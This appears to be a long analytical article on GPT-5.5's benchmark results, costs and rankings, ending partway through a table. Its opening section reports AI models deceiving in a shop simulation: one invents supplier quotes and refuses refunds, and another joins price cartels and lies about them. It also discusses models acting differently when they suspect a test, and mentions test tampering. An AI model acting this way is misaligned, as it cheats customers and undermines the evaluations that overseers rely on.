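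GPT-5.5 finished with $7,523.84, third of 35 models in Doroshenko's list of results. It did better than GPT-5.4 and about as well as Opus 4.6, but worse than Opus 4.7. All of them ran the shop poorly by human standards. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about eight times GPT-5.5's total.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same market. There GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7.

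Andon Labs was more interested in how the models made their money. Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to bargain prices down, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none.

Andon Labs found that Opus's dishonesty mostly doesn't explain why it did better when playing alone. Lying to suppliers led to worse deals than honest negotiation, and refusing refunds saved only about $424. Opus could have kept nearly all its profit while behaving well.

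GPT-5.5 was not entirely honest either. It joined price cartels, in which competing sellers agree to keep prices up, and sometimes lied when confronted about them. Andon Labs called the cartels "semi-concerning", which seems mild. Price-fixing costs every customer money, including those who never ask for a refund, and can violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Higher prices may also have helped GPT-5.5 win.

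### Was Claude just playing a game?

Each model's instructions were to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Mowshowitz suggested that Opus and Mythos might have realised they were in a test and lied as players do in Diplomacy, a board game in which deception is expected. If so, the results are weak evidence of what Claude would do with a real shop.

He also argued against this, saying that a clever game player would be honest at first to build trust and cheat near the end, but Opus lied throughout. Andon Labs took this as a sign that lying was an inherent habit rather than a strategy for a better score. The argument isn't decisive, because Opus may have been playing a game badly.

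People who discussed the results online disagreed about whether playing a game would excuse deception. One commenter thought an honest model may deceive in a game as long as it can tell games from reality. Another replied that many people wouldn't cheat their customers even in a simulation that graded them only on earnings. Such people do bluff in Diplomacy, but all the players there have agreed to it, and nobody had told Opus that lying was part of this game.

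The second commenter has the better case. GPT-5.5 got the same instructions and paid its refunds, so the wording didn't force a model to cheat. An agent at work will also often be unsure whether it is being tested. If it behaves badly whenever it suspects a test, it may do the same on a real job that it mistakes for one.

Andon Labs' later reports give the game explanation some support. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that a model could excuse bad conduct to itself if it didn't think real people were affected. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but apparently to avoid punishment within the simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next Claude model as a step back. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 then paid customers just $8.54 across six Arena runs and broke 11 truces with its competitors,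 while the GPT model in the same test broke two. The difference between Claude and GPT models was therefore not limited to Opus 4.7.

Mowshowitz proposed giving Claude a similar shop in the real world, with equally low stakes, to see whether it pays refunds.

### Tests that GPT-5.5 did not win

Not every early result favoured GPT-5.5. On WeirdML it scored 67.1% in launch week, well above GPT-5.4's 57.4% but behind Opus 4.7's 76.4%.

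WeirdML consists of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, described in *WeirdML*, the model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 examples to recognise a shape among 512 points on a plane. Some of the points outline a circle, star or other shape, and the rest are noise. In another, the program must use the list of moves from a chess game between beginners to predict who won. The model can submit code five times, with feedback after each of the first four attempts, and the best attempt counts.

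The launch-week comparison, which GPT-5.5 lost, had reasoning switched off. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% at xhigh effort and placed first among 121 entries. *Agentic WeirdML* reports that Opus 4.7's best score in the regular test was still 76.4%, at its "high" setting. Neither comparison is quite fair to both models, since Opus has effort levels above high and may not have had the extra reasoning that raised GPT-5.5's score by almost 18 points.

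In the next test, both models had tools and a graphics processor, and could experiment before submitting anything. GPT-5.5 worked in Codex and Opus in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 averaged 88.3% and Opus 87.9%, which is a tie, because Opus's two runs differed by more than 5 points. The tools added 11.5 points to Opus's score but only 3.3 to GPT-5.5's. This comparison is the most relevant of the three for anyone who uses these models as agents.

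Claude kept its lead on BullshitBench, which tests whether a model objects to questions based on nonsense. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4 on it. This fits the AA-Omniscience result, where GPT-5.5 also tended to answer questions it shouldn't have.

Both models did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which puts a model into small video games without explaining the rules. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, the old arcade game with a bat and ball, and scored 0% on it. Opus solved the first level of another game in 37 actions, but only by luck. It had misunderstood what a click did, and it learned nothing useful for the next level. Both models based their theory of how a game worked on something that looked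 familiar on the screen.

### Five weeks in first place

GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index until 28 May, five weeks after its release. Claude Opus 4.8 then took first place with 61.4 points to GPT-5.5's 60.2, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This 1.2-point gap is much closer to the likely error than GPT-5.5's original lead was. But Opus 4.8 also had a clear lead on GDPval-AA, where its rating implies that it would beat GPT-5.5 about 67% of the time.

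In June, Claude Fable 5 led the revised index with 60 points but was unavailable at the time. Opus 4.8 had 56 and GPT-5.5 had 55. GPT-5.5 might have ranked first among the available models if it had guessed less. Version 4.1 of the index gives 4% of the total to avoiding hallucinations. At the rates measured in April and May, GPT-5.5 got about 0.6 points from this and Opus 4.8 about 2.6. With the same knowledge but Opus 4.8's hallucination rate, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 57, or perhaps slightly less, because some of the guesses it gave up must have been right.

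By August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and OpenAI's customers had moved on to GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis still used GPT-5.5 as a baseline. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that joined the index in September, fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000 and uses GPT-5.5 as one of its three graders.

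## Did GPT-5.5 cost more to use, and how does cost change the ranking?

GPT-5.5 cost about 20% more to run than GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index, and many users saw a bigger increase. At its highest effort setting, it was still about 30% cheaper than Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tests, and a lower setting cut the cost much further.

Developers pay one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). Every listed these API prices at launch, in dollars per million tokens:

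| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 | $180 |

Output includes the model's internal reasoning, so even a two-line answer can be expensive. Reading 10,000 tokens and writing 2,000 costs 5.5 cents with GPT-5.4, 11 cents with GPT-5.5, 10 cents with Opus 4.7 and 66 cents with GPT-5.5 Pro.

Few customers paid exactly these rates. OpenAI charged a tenth of the input price for recently processed text that was still in its cache. But if a prompt was longer than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for the whole session. GPT-5.5's largest gains over GPT-5.4 came on texts longer than 512,000 tokens, so anyone who wanted those gains paid the surcharge.

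The prices look high now. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 on its rate card for business users of ChatGPT.

### Twice the price, fewer tokens

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort used about 40% fewer output tokens on the index than GPT-5.4 did. At twice the price per token, that works out to about 1.2 times the cost, which matches the 20% rise Artificial Analysis measured.

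A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.5 is here! Available in the API, Codex and ChatGPT today* gave the counts as 120 million tokens for GPT-5.4 and 75 million for GPT-5.5. At twice the price per token, that 37.5% drop would still make the output 25% more expensive. This calculation leaves out input. If GPT-5.5 had used as many input tokens as GPT-5.4, the total cost would have risen by more than 25%, so it presumably used fewer of those too. An agent typically processes its earlier work again at every step, so finishing in fewer steps reduces input as well as output.

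To cost the same as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 would have had to halve its token use.

OpenAI admitted in its launch post that GPT-5.5 was priced higher, but put more emphasis on the model being "much more token efficient". It also advertised top results on Artificial Analysis's coding index at half the cost of competing models. That claim compares GPT-5.5 with rivals, so it can be true even though GPT-5.5 cost more than OpenAI's previous model. Mowshowitz summarised OpenAI's position as a higher headline price but lower real costs. The index results don't support the claim that real costs were lower.

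OpenAI also told Every that on hard tasks, better reasoning and fewer retries can make a finished job cheaper. This is plausible. If GPT-5.4 needs two attempts at a job and GPT-5.5 needs one, GPT-5.5 is cheaper even at 1.2 times the cost per attempt. But the saving depends on how often GPT-5.4 failed, and it seldom failed on easy work.

### Why users reached their limits sooner

ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so they notice a price rise as a smaller allowance. The Plus plan allowed 15 to 80 messages every five hours with GPT-5.5, 20–25% fewer than the 20 to 100 it allowed with GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* page. Codex charged twice as many credits per token for GPT-5.5, according to AI Code Limits' *OpenAI Codex credits*. Since the allowance shrank by only 20–25%, OpenAI must have expected a typical message to use at least a third fewer tokens with GPT-5.5.

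GPT-5.5 can therefore use tokens efficiently, cost 20% more and still draw complaints about limits. OpenAI measured tokens, Artificial Analysis measured dollars, and subscribers looked at how much work they could do before reaching their Codex limits. If each job costs 1.2 times as much, a fixed allowance covers 17% fewer jobs.

Costs rose more for some customers because their work differed from the tasks in the index. In *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, Summerville (2026) studied billing records from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Among users who mainly used GPT-5.4 just before the launch and GPT-5.5 just after it, the average cost per million tokens rose by 49% to 92%, depending on prompt length.

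The cost increase was largest for prompts under 2,000 tokens. The median answer to these was already short and grew slightly with GPT-5.5, from 121 to 129 tokens, so shorter answers didn't offset the doubled price. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the median answer became 52% longer. Answers got shorter, by 19–34%, only for prompts above 10,000 tokens.

The default settings may have contributed to the higher cost. According to Every, GPT-5.4 did no reasoning unless the developer asked for it, while GPT-5.5 reasoned at medium effort by default. A developer who changed only the model's name in a program could pay twice as much per token and also use more tokens.

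Summerville's figures probably overstate the rise in cost for agent work. He measured cost per token rather than per finished job, so his figures leave out any saving from GPT-5.5 finishing a job in fewer requests. The figures are a better guide for simple, high-volume products. One developer in the OpenAI forum who was building a form-filling tool refused even to consider GPT-5.5, because the profit margin would go "from thin to negative".

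The most extreme complaints are harder to explain by price. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 Codex Quota Drains Quickly* (2026), a user reported that splitting up about 2,000 lines of code took 25% of the weekly limit, when similar jobs usually took 2–4%. That is at least a sixfold increase, and the new price accounts for a factor of two at most. A higher effort setting could account for some of the rest. Two others said their allowance shrank while they weren't using Codex, which suggests a fault in the metering. Several people in the thread had the same trouble with older models.

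### The ranking at each effort level

GPT-5.5 took first place on the index at its xhigh setting. Artificial Analysis tested all five levels, and its scores for the other four appear in Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 (medium)* (2026), *GPT-5.5 (high)*, *GPT-5.5 (low)* and *GPT-5.5 (Non-reasoning)*. The table combines the scores with token counts from the forum and Artificial Analysis's costs for running the whole index. The costs for GPT-5.5 at xhigh and for GPT-5.4 are calculated from percentages Artificial Analysis published. A dash marks a missing figure.

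| Model and effort | Index score | Output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | 75 million | about $3,400 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 45 million | – |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | 22 million | about $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 51 | – | about $500 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 41 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 57 | 120 million | about $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 57 | – | about $4,800 |
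| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | – | about $900 |

Four rows have a score of 57, and the most expensive cost more than five times as much as the cheapest. Opus 4.7 cost the most, even though its output price is lower than GPT-5.5's, because the bill also depends on how much text a model processes and generates. Comparing costs in dollars also accounts for differences in how much text each company's tokens hold.

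METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two simple ways to include cost in a comparison. The first is to fix the score and compare costs. At a score of 57, Gemini is the cheapest, followed by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The second is to fix the budget and compare scores. With $1,000, Gemini scores highest, because GPT-5.5 is over budget at medium effort and scores only 51 at low effort. With $4,000, GPT-5.5 scores highest, with 60.

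GPT-5.5 was the best choice on the index only for someone who wanted more than 57 points and would pay for them. Each extra point cost about $120 when going from low to medium effort, and more than $600 when going from medium to xhigh. According to Artificial Analysis, users also waited about 29 seconds for the answer to begin at xhigh, compared with under 7 seconds at medium.

Gemini's low cost can be misleading, because models with equal average scores can differ widely on particular jobs. Gemini scored far below GPT-5.5 at xhigh on GDPval-AA, the office-work test in the index, so a firm that wants finished spreadsheets would probably not save money by choosing Gemini.

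GPT-5.5 Pro also uses more computation and costs six times as much per token. In OpenAI's launch table, it scored 4.2 points higher than the standard GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 2.6 points lower on GDPval, OpenAI's own version of the office-work test.

### Does a single score still make sense?

When GPT-5.5 came out, Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that comparing models by a single number had not made sense since 2024. He wrote that "intelligence is a function of inference compute", meaning the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, and these give better answers when they use more of it. Brown wanted people to compare intelligence per token or per dollar.

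In June 2026, Brown called for evaluators to plot each model's performance against the computing it used, according to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. Each model would then have a curve instead of a single score, and two models' curves could cross, so their ranking could depend on how much computing they used. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he applied the same argument to safety. A dangerous ability may appear only when a model uses a lot of computing on a task, so a test that allows only a little can miss it.

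Comparing models by both score and cost helps OpenAI, Brown's employer, at least against Anthropic. A chart of the two shows GPT-5.5 matching Opus 4.7 at a quarter of the price, which looks much better than a 3-point lead. But the same chart shows Gemini matching GPT-5.5 for less money, and OpenAI already ranked first by score alone, so Brown's argument isn't simply advertising.

Mowshowitz agreed that a full picture needs cost and speed as well as intelligence, but he still thought it meaningful to ask what a model can solve with essentially unlimited computing. He argued that ability matters most for some tasks, because a model below the minimum level they require can't do them however much anyone spends.

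The index results support Brown on how to rank the leading models. Changing the effort setting moves GPT-5.5's score by 19 points, more than six times its 3-point lead over its rivals. From medium to xhigh, each doubling of output tokens added roughly 2 points, so nearly tripling the tokens adds about as much as that lead. A table that omits the effort level therefore leaves out a setting that can change a model's score by more than the gaps between the leading models.

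These figures are less useful for testing Mowshowitz's claim, because they don't show whether GPT-5.4 could have matched GPT-5.5 by using more tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 3 points less despite using 60% more tokens, but if it also gained 2 points per doubling, it would have reached a score of 60 with about 340 million tokens. No run of that size has been published, and the two men disagree about whether the gains would have continued that far.

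Individual tests give him more support. On SciCode, the scientific programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 55.9% at high effort and 55.8% at xhigh, so the extra thinking didn't raise the score. Factual recall is an even clearer case, because GPT-5.5's gain on AA-Omniscience came mostly from knowledge, and thinking for longer can't supply a date the model never learned.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that extra computing brought diminishing returns and then a plateau. But the paper's chart compares different models that used different numbers of tokens, so it can't show how one model would perform with more tokens.

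In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with increasing token budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks needed 10 million tokens or more. On one simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench's medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

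AISI also found that newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones and could solve harder tasks. This is close to Mowshowitz's threshold, and METR sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any price. Brown's curves can also show this if evaluators extend them far enough. An older model's curve would flatten if the model were below the threshold, while the newer model's would keep rising.

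## What did first place on Google's Android Bench show?

GPT-5.5 held first place on Android Bench, Google's leaderboard for Android programming, from 5 May to 8 July 2026. During that time it led GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 1.6 points out of 100, which is too little to show that it was better than either. When Google reran the models in July with a new harness, GPT-5.5 moved about 6 points ahead of both but lost first place to Claude Fable 5.

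### How the test works

Google started with 38,989 pull requests from Android projects on GitHub. A pull request is a set of edits that a programmer proposes to an open-source project, which the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or refuse. An automated filter kept those that came from popular projects, were no more than three years old, included tests and fixed a reported problem. Reviewers then checked that the code compiled and that the description gave enough information. Finally, an Android specialist checked that each task was complex enough and really concerned Android.

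The filter also threw out some good candidates, so Google wrote the tests or problem descriptions they lacked. It rewrote other descriptions that left out part of what the change was supposed to do. The final set has 100 tasks, 88 from pull requests and 12 written by experts, according to Harbor's *android-bench*, the page for the published dataset. The rewriting probably helped GPT-5.5, whose users complained most about how it handled incomplete requests.

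Each attempt at a task goes like this:

1. The model receives the description of the problem and the project's code.
2. It reads and edits files by issuing commands through a simple harness called mini-swe-agent, and produces a patch, which is a list of its changes to the code.
3. Google's software applies the patch and runs the task's tests. Some of these check small pieces of code separately, and others run the app on an emulated phone.
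4. If the tests pass, the task counts as solved. A patch that is almost right gets nothing.

In May, Google ran each model on all 100 tasks ten times, according to 9to5Google's *Google just tested a bunch of new AI models for Android* (2026). The score is the average percentage of tasks solved, so GPT-5.5's 74.0 means it solved about 74 tasks per run, though not necessarily the same ones each time.

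Most of the tasks are small, with a median change of 32 lines of code. Nearly half are under 27 lines, and the largest is 435. When Google launched the leaderboard in March, McCullough (2026) explained in *Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench* that the tasks include repairing apps broken by a new Android release and getting wearable devices to communicate over a network. Small repairs suit GPT-5.5, since CodeRabbit's testers found that it tended to make the smallest change that fixed a bug.

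Every model worked in the same harness, so GPT-5.5 ran without Codex and Claude without Claude Code. McCullough wrote that Google wanted to measure the models themselves, not their skill as agents. Sharing a harness makes the comparison fairer, but less like the way most developers use the models.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

For most tasks, the project's maintainers had already published the correct solution, so memorisation is a risk here as it is on SWE-Bench Pro.

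Google has two safeguards against this. It puts a "canary string" in every task file, a distinctive sequence of characters that AI developers can search for to keep the file out of their training data. Its staff also read the records of successful runs to check that the model had fixed the problem and not just found a way to pass the tests.

The canary string and the audits do little about the chance that a model saw the solutions in the original projects during training. The canary string is in Google's task files, but the merged solutions are also on GitHub in files without it. A reviewer reading a correct fix can't easily tell whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The audits are better at catching a model that tampers with a test or exploits a badly written one.

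Google hasn't published an estimate of how much memorisation affected any model's score. GPT-5.5's lead was so small that memorising one or two more solutions than its rivals could have produced it.

### The May results

Google launched the leaderboard on 5 March with its own Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place, on 72.4. GPT-5.4 had tied with it by 7 April. Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) shows GPT-5.5 already in first place on 5 May, although 9to5Google's report on the 18 May update said there was "a new king in town". GPT-5.5 had the same score on both dates. The update added many open-weight models and figures for time and cost.

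These are the top four from 18 May. The last column is the cost of a run divided by the average number of tasks solved.

| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Hours per run | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 66.8–80.5 | 15.5 | $133.90 | $1.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 65.4–79.3 | 21.2 | $91.70 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.4 | 65.1–78.8 | 11.5 | $49.00 | $0.68 |
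| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7 | 60.5–75.9 | 11.6 | $124.30 | $1.81 |

Google ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 above its own competing model on Android Bench, which makes crude favouritism unlikely.

The leaderboards for this version of the test don't show which reasoning effort Google used. The Artificial Analysis results showed that this setting can change GPT-5.5's score by far more than 1.6 points.

### What does a lead of 1.6 points support?

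Google gives 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges around each score that show how far chance alone could have moved it. GPT-5.5's interval extends about 7 points either way, even though the model made about 1,000 attempts.

The interval is wide because there are only 100 tasks. If luck in each attempt were the only source of error, 1,000 attempts would give an interval of at most 2.7 points either way. But a different 100 tasks might have suited GPT-5.5 better or worse, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A model that solved the same 74 tasks in every run would score exactly 74.0 each time, however well or badly it would do on other tasks.

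Google evidently accounts for the choice of tasks in its intervals, since they are much wider than 2.7 points. It probably calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks from its results and measuring how much the average varies. That would explain why the lower end for Opus 4.7 moved from 61.2 to 60.5 and then to 61.0 on successive boards while its score stayed at 68.7.

The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, that is √(6.9² + 7.0²), or about 9.8 points. On a very large set of similar tasks, GPT-5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points behind GPT-5.4 to 11 points ahead. From these figures alone, the chance that it is ahead is about 63%. Google would need roughly 3,700 tasks to shrink the margin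 to 1.6 points.

This calculation is too pessimistic, however, because it treats the models as if each had its own set of tasks, when they had the same set. If Google happened to choose easy tasks, both scores went up, and the gap between them may hardly have changed.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. To judge whether GPT-5.5's lead reflects a real improvement, we would need the results for each task. The lead amounts to about 16 extra solutions in 1,000 attempts. If GPT-5.5 solved each of 16 tasks one more time than GPT-5.4 and did no worse on the others, that would be good evidence of a small but real improvement. If it gained 100 solutions on some tasks and lost 84 on others, the lead could easily disappear with a different set of tasks. Both cases give scores of 74.0 and 72.4, and the archived boards from May show only totals.

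In the May results, GPT-5.5's interval lies entirely above those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.4) and Kimi K2.6 (58.6), so it was very probably better than both at this kind of task. It was probably also a little better than GPT-5.4, but the main evidence for that is that it beat GPT-5.4 on nearly all of OpenAI's tests, and first place on Android Bench adds little.

### What did the extra tasks cost?

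GPT-5.5 cost $42 more per run than GPT-5.4 and solved 1.6 more tasks, so each additional solution cost about $26. Each additional solution over Gemini cost about $53. A team with good tests could run Gemini twice for less than one run of GPT-5.5 and keep whichever patch passed.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 cost the same per solved task. Opus was cheaper to run but solved fewer.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 used almost the same total number of tokens on Android Bench, 64.5 and 64.2 (presumably in millions), according to figures 9to5Google copied from the board. GPT-5.5 saved tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, but not here. Its price per token was twice GPT-5.4's, yet a run cost only 46% more, most likely because it wrote fewer of the expensive output tokens or because more of its input came from the cheaper cache.

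Google warns that a model can look cheap because it gives up early, and recommends comparing costs only between models with similar scores. The top four models have close enough scores to compare. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.16 per solved task, but it solved only 52.7% of the tasks, too few to compare its cost with theirs. Cost per solved task also leaves out the work of finding and fixing the failures, which a person has to do.

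### What changed in July?

GPT-5.5 was still first on 9 June with 74.0. The only notable model Google added that day, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came sixth. Claude Opus 4.8 was already out, but Google didn't add it until July, when it scored 72.4, which would not have been enough for first place in June.

Google then replaced the software it used to run the test, a change Lopez-Latorre (2026) announced on 8 July in *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*. It moved to Harbor, a shared standard for running such tests, and to a newer version of mini-swe-agent. The old version searched the model's text for commands. In the new one, the model calls a command-line tool directly through the API, as AI companies' own coding agents generally do. Google also revised its standing instructions to the models, and its *Android Bench* page for July lists five runs per model instead of ten.

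Google ran the models again under the new conditions:

| Model | Score on 9 June | Score on 8 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 84.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 80.2 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 74.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.4 | 73.7 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.7 | 71.1 | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4 | 67.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.0 | 62.5 | +20.5 |

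The 17 models that appear on both boards gained 5.5 points on average, and none scored lower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gained 20.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with Lopez-Latorre's description of the change as "a minor shift in scoring".

Both boards used the same tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the changes. Luck in individual attempts would rarely move a score by more than 4 or 5 points between them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore not have improved at all, but GPT-5.5 almost certainly did. Opus 4.7's time fell from 11.6 to 7.0 hours and its cost from $124 to $97, so its unchanged score is a coincidence, not an old result that Google carried over.

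A score on Android Bench therefore measures a model in a particular harness. The July changes raised GPT-5.5's score by almost four times its lead in May. If Google had kept GPT-5.5's old score of 74.0 and rerun only the other models, GPT-5.5 would have been fourth, just behind GPT-5.4. We can't tell which change helped it most, because Google made several at once. But the July result is probably the better guide for developers, since they mostly use the model with tools it can call directly.

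Between May and July, the cost of running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks also rose, from $48 to $87 per run, or from $0.66 to $1.19 per solved task. Gemini had been by far the cheapest of the top four in May, but in July it was slightly more expensive than GPT-5.4, which cost $1.13 per solved task. GPT-5.5's cost per solved task fell a little, to $1.72.

### How strong was the July result?

GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 grew to 11.5 points. The margin for that gap, calculated as before, is about 10.1 points, so the lead is larger than chance would normally produce, although the models' intervals overlap (GPT-5.5's goes down to 73.5 and Opus's goes up to 76.4). Results for each task aren't needed to reach this conclusion.

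Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, the other test of repairs to existing projects, but its lead evidently didn't extend to small Android repairs in Google's harness. A team choosing between the two models for Android work had more reason to trust the Android test.

The lead over GPT-5.4 was now 6.1 points, with a margin of error of about 9.9 points. This is more convincing than the earlier 1.6-point lead but still not conclusive.

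Fable 5's win calls for the same caution as GPT-5.5's narrow lead in May. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 7.9, though 9to5Google called the lead "rather comfortable". Fable 5 was probably the better model, given its results elsewhere, and it was also faster and slightly cheaper to run.

By 11 August, newer models had clearly passed GPT-5.5. Google's *Android Bench* page for that date lists an entry with exactly GPT-5.5's July score, time and cost in eighth place out of 32. The seven models above it scored between 86.8 and 91.8, and the top model's interval starts at 87.4, above the upper end of GPT-5.5's. One of the seven cost only $7.20 per run, or about 8 cents per solved task.

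### Did Google test GPT-5.5 on the harder version?

With the best models solving about 90% of the tasks, the test had little room left to separate them. On 16 September Google introduced a much harder one in Google's *Android Bench 2.0* (2026). It has 30 tasks that would take an engineer days or even weeks. Google divides them into four groups:

- 9 tasks that involve creating an app, mostly parts of a food-delivery app called Food Vibes
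- 13 migrations, in which the model moves an existing app to a different library or design, sometimes across more than 200 files
- 6 new features for existing apps
- 2 conversions of apps built with cross-platform tools into native Android apps

Google keeps the tasks private this time. Food Vibes has never been public, and the projects had not made the migrations themselves, so there is no published solution for a model to have memorized. The new board ranks combinations of model and coding agent, because each model now works in an agent, usually its own developer's, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's.

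The main score is still the share of attempts that succeed completely, but Google adds a completion rate for partial work. It is a weighted average of how well the app functions, whether existing features still work, whether the model followed the instructions and whether the screens look right. Google sets the rate to zero if the code doesn't compile or the model cheated. In one of Google's examples, a converted app got full marks for function and instructions but 0.83 for appearance. Appearance counted for two thirds of that task, so the attempt had a completion rate of 0.89 but still failed.

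GPT-5.5 has no published result on version 2.0. It is missing from all five archived boards, dated from 17 September to 11 November, and from Google's *Android Bench 2.0* leaderboard as it stood on 24 November. When version 2.0 came out, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5.5 and was about to withdraw it from ChatGPT, so Google had little reason to include it. On the first board, GPT-6 Astra led with 28.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.3%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 4.7% and 3.3%. Scores varied so much within one generation that we can't estimate what GPT-5.5 would have scored.

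The new test is less precise than the old one because it has fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in November with 40.0%, with an interval from 24% to 56%. But Google now publishes the results for each task, so we can make the comparison that we couldn't make with the May boards.

Sonnet 5.5 was 2.7 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but that lead is no evidence that Sonnet is better. Each model succeeded more often than the other on six tasks, and they tied on the other 18.

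Sonnet's interval also overlaps with that of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 22.7%. Sonnet did better on 11 tasks and Fable on one, again with 18 ties. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. This comparison therefore shows a clear difference, while the earlier one shows a tie, even though the intervals overlap in both. However, several tasks concern the same app, so they aren't fully independent, and Sonnet ran at a higher effort setting.

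Google has published the 100 tasks of the original test, so anyone who still has access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 could compare them in the same way.

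## What does a one-point lead on LMArena mean?

A one-point lead on LMArena means almost nothing. The site ranks models by users' votes, and a model that leads another by one point is expected to win 50.14% of their comparisons, or about 5,014 out of 10,000.

LMArena, renamed Arena in early 2026, is a site where visitors vote on two anonymous answers to their own requests. GPT-5.5 did worse with these voters than on most scored tests. It ranked seventh on the main board four days after its release, and Claude models led most of the other boards.

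### From votes to ratings

Visitors can vote for either answer or call it a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a published set of these votes, records a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Different pairs of models almost never get the same request, so the votes, unlike the results of Android Bench 2.0, can't be used to compare two models task by task.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If one model's number is d points higher than another's, its predicted chance of winning a vote is

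P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Arena chooses the set of scores that makes the actual votes as likely as possible. People call these Elo scores because chess ratings use the same scale. Chess ratings change after every game, but Arena calculates its scores from all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. If Arena added 100 points to every model's score, the predictions would stay the same. A score of 1,500 on the text board therefore isn't comparable to 1,500 on the board for building websites.

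The method also compares models that voters have never judged side by side. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result corresponds to a gap of just over 70 points, so A should be about 141 points ahead of C and win 69% of the time. This lets Arena rate a new model without thousands of votes against every rival. The prediction fails if C is good at the things A does badly, because a single score doesn't show which tasks a model does well.

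Arena discards some votes before calculating scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena limits how many votes it keeps for the most often repeated requests, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, because those votes are no longer blind. In September 2025 it began removing voters whose choices looked arbitrary.

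### How many votes would settle one point?

If two models are compared only with each other, the 95% margin of error on the leader's share of n votes is about 0.98/√n. A one-point lead puts the leader's expected share only 0.00144 above one half. The margin of error shrinks to that size after (0.98/0.00144)², or about 460,000, votes.

Larger leads need far fewer votes:

| Lead in points | Predicted share of wins | Direct votes needed |
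|---|---|---|
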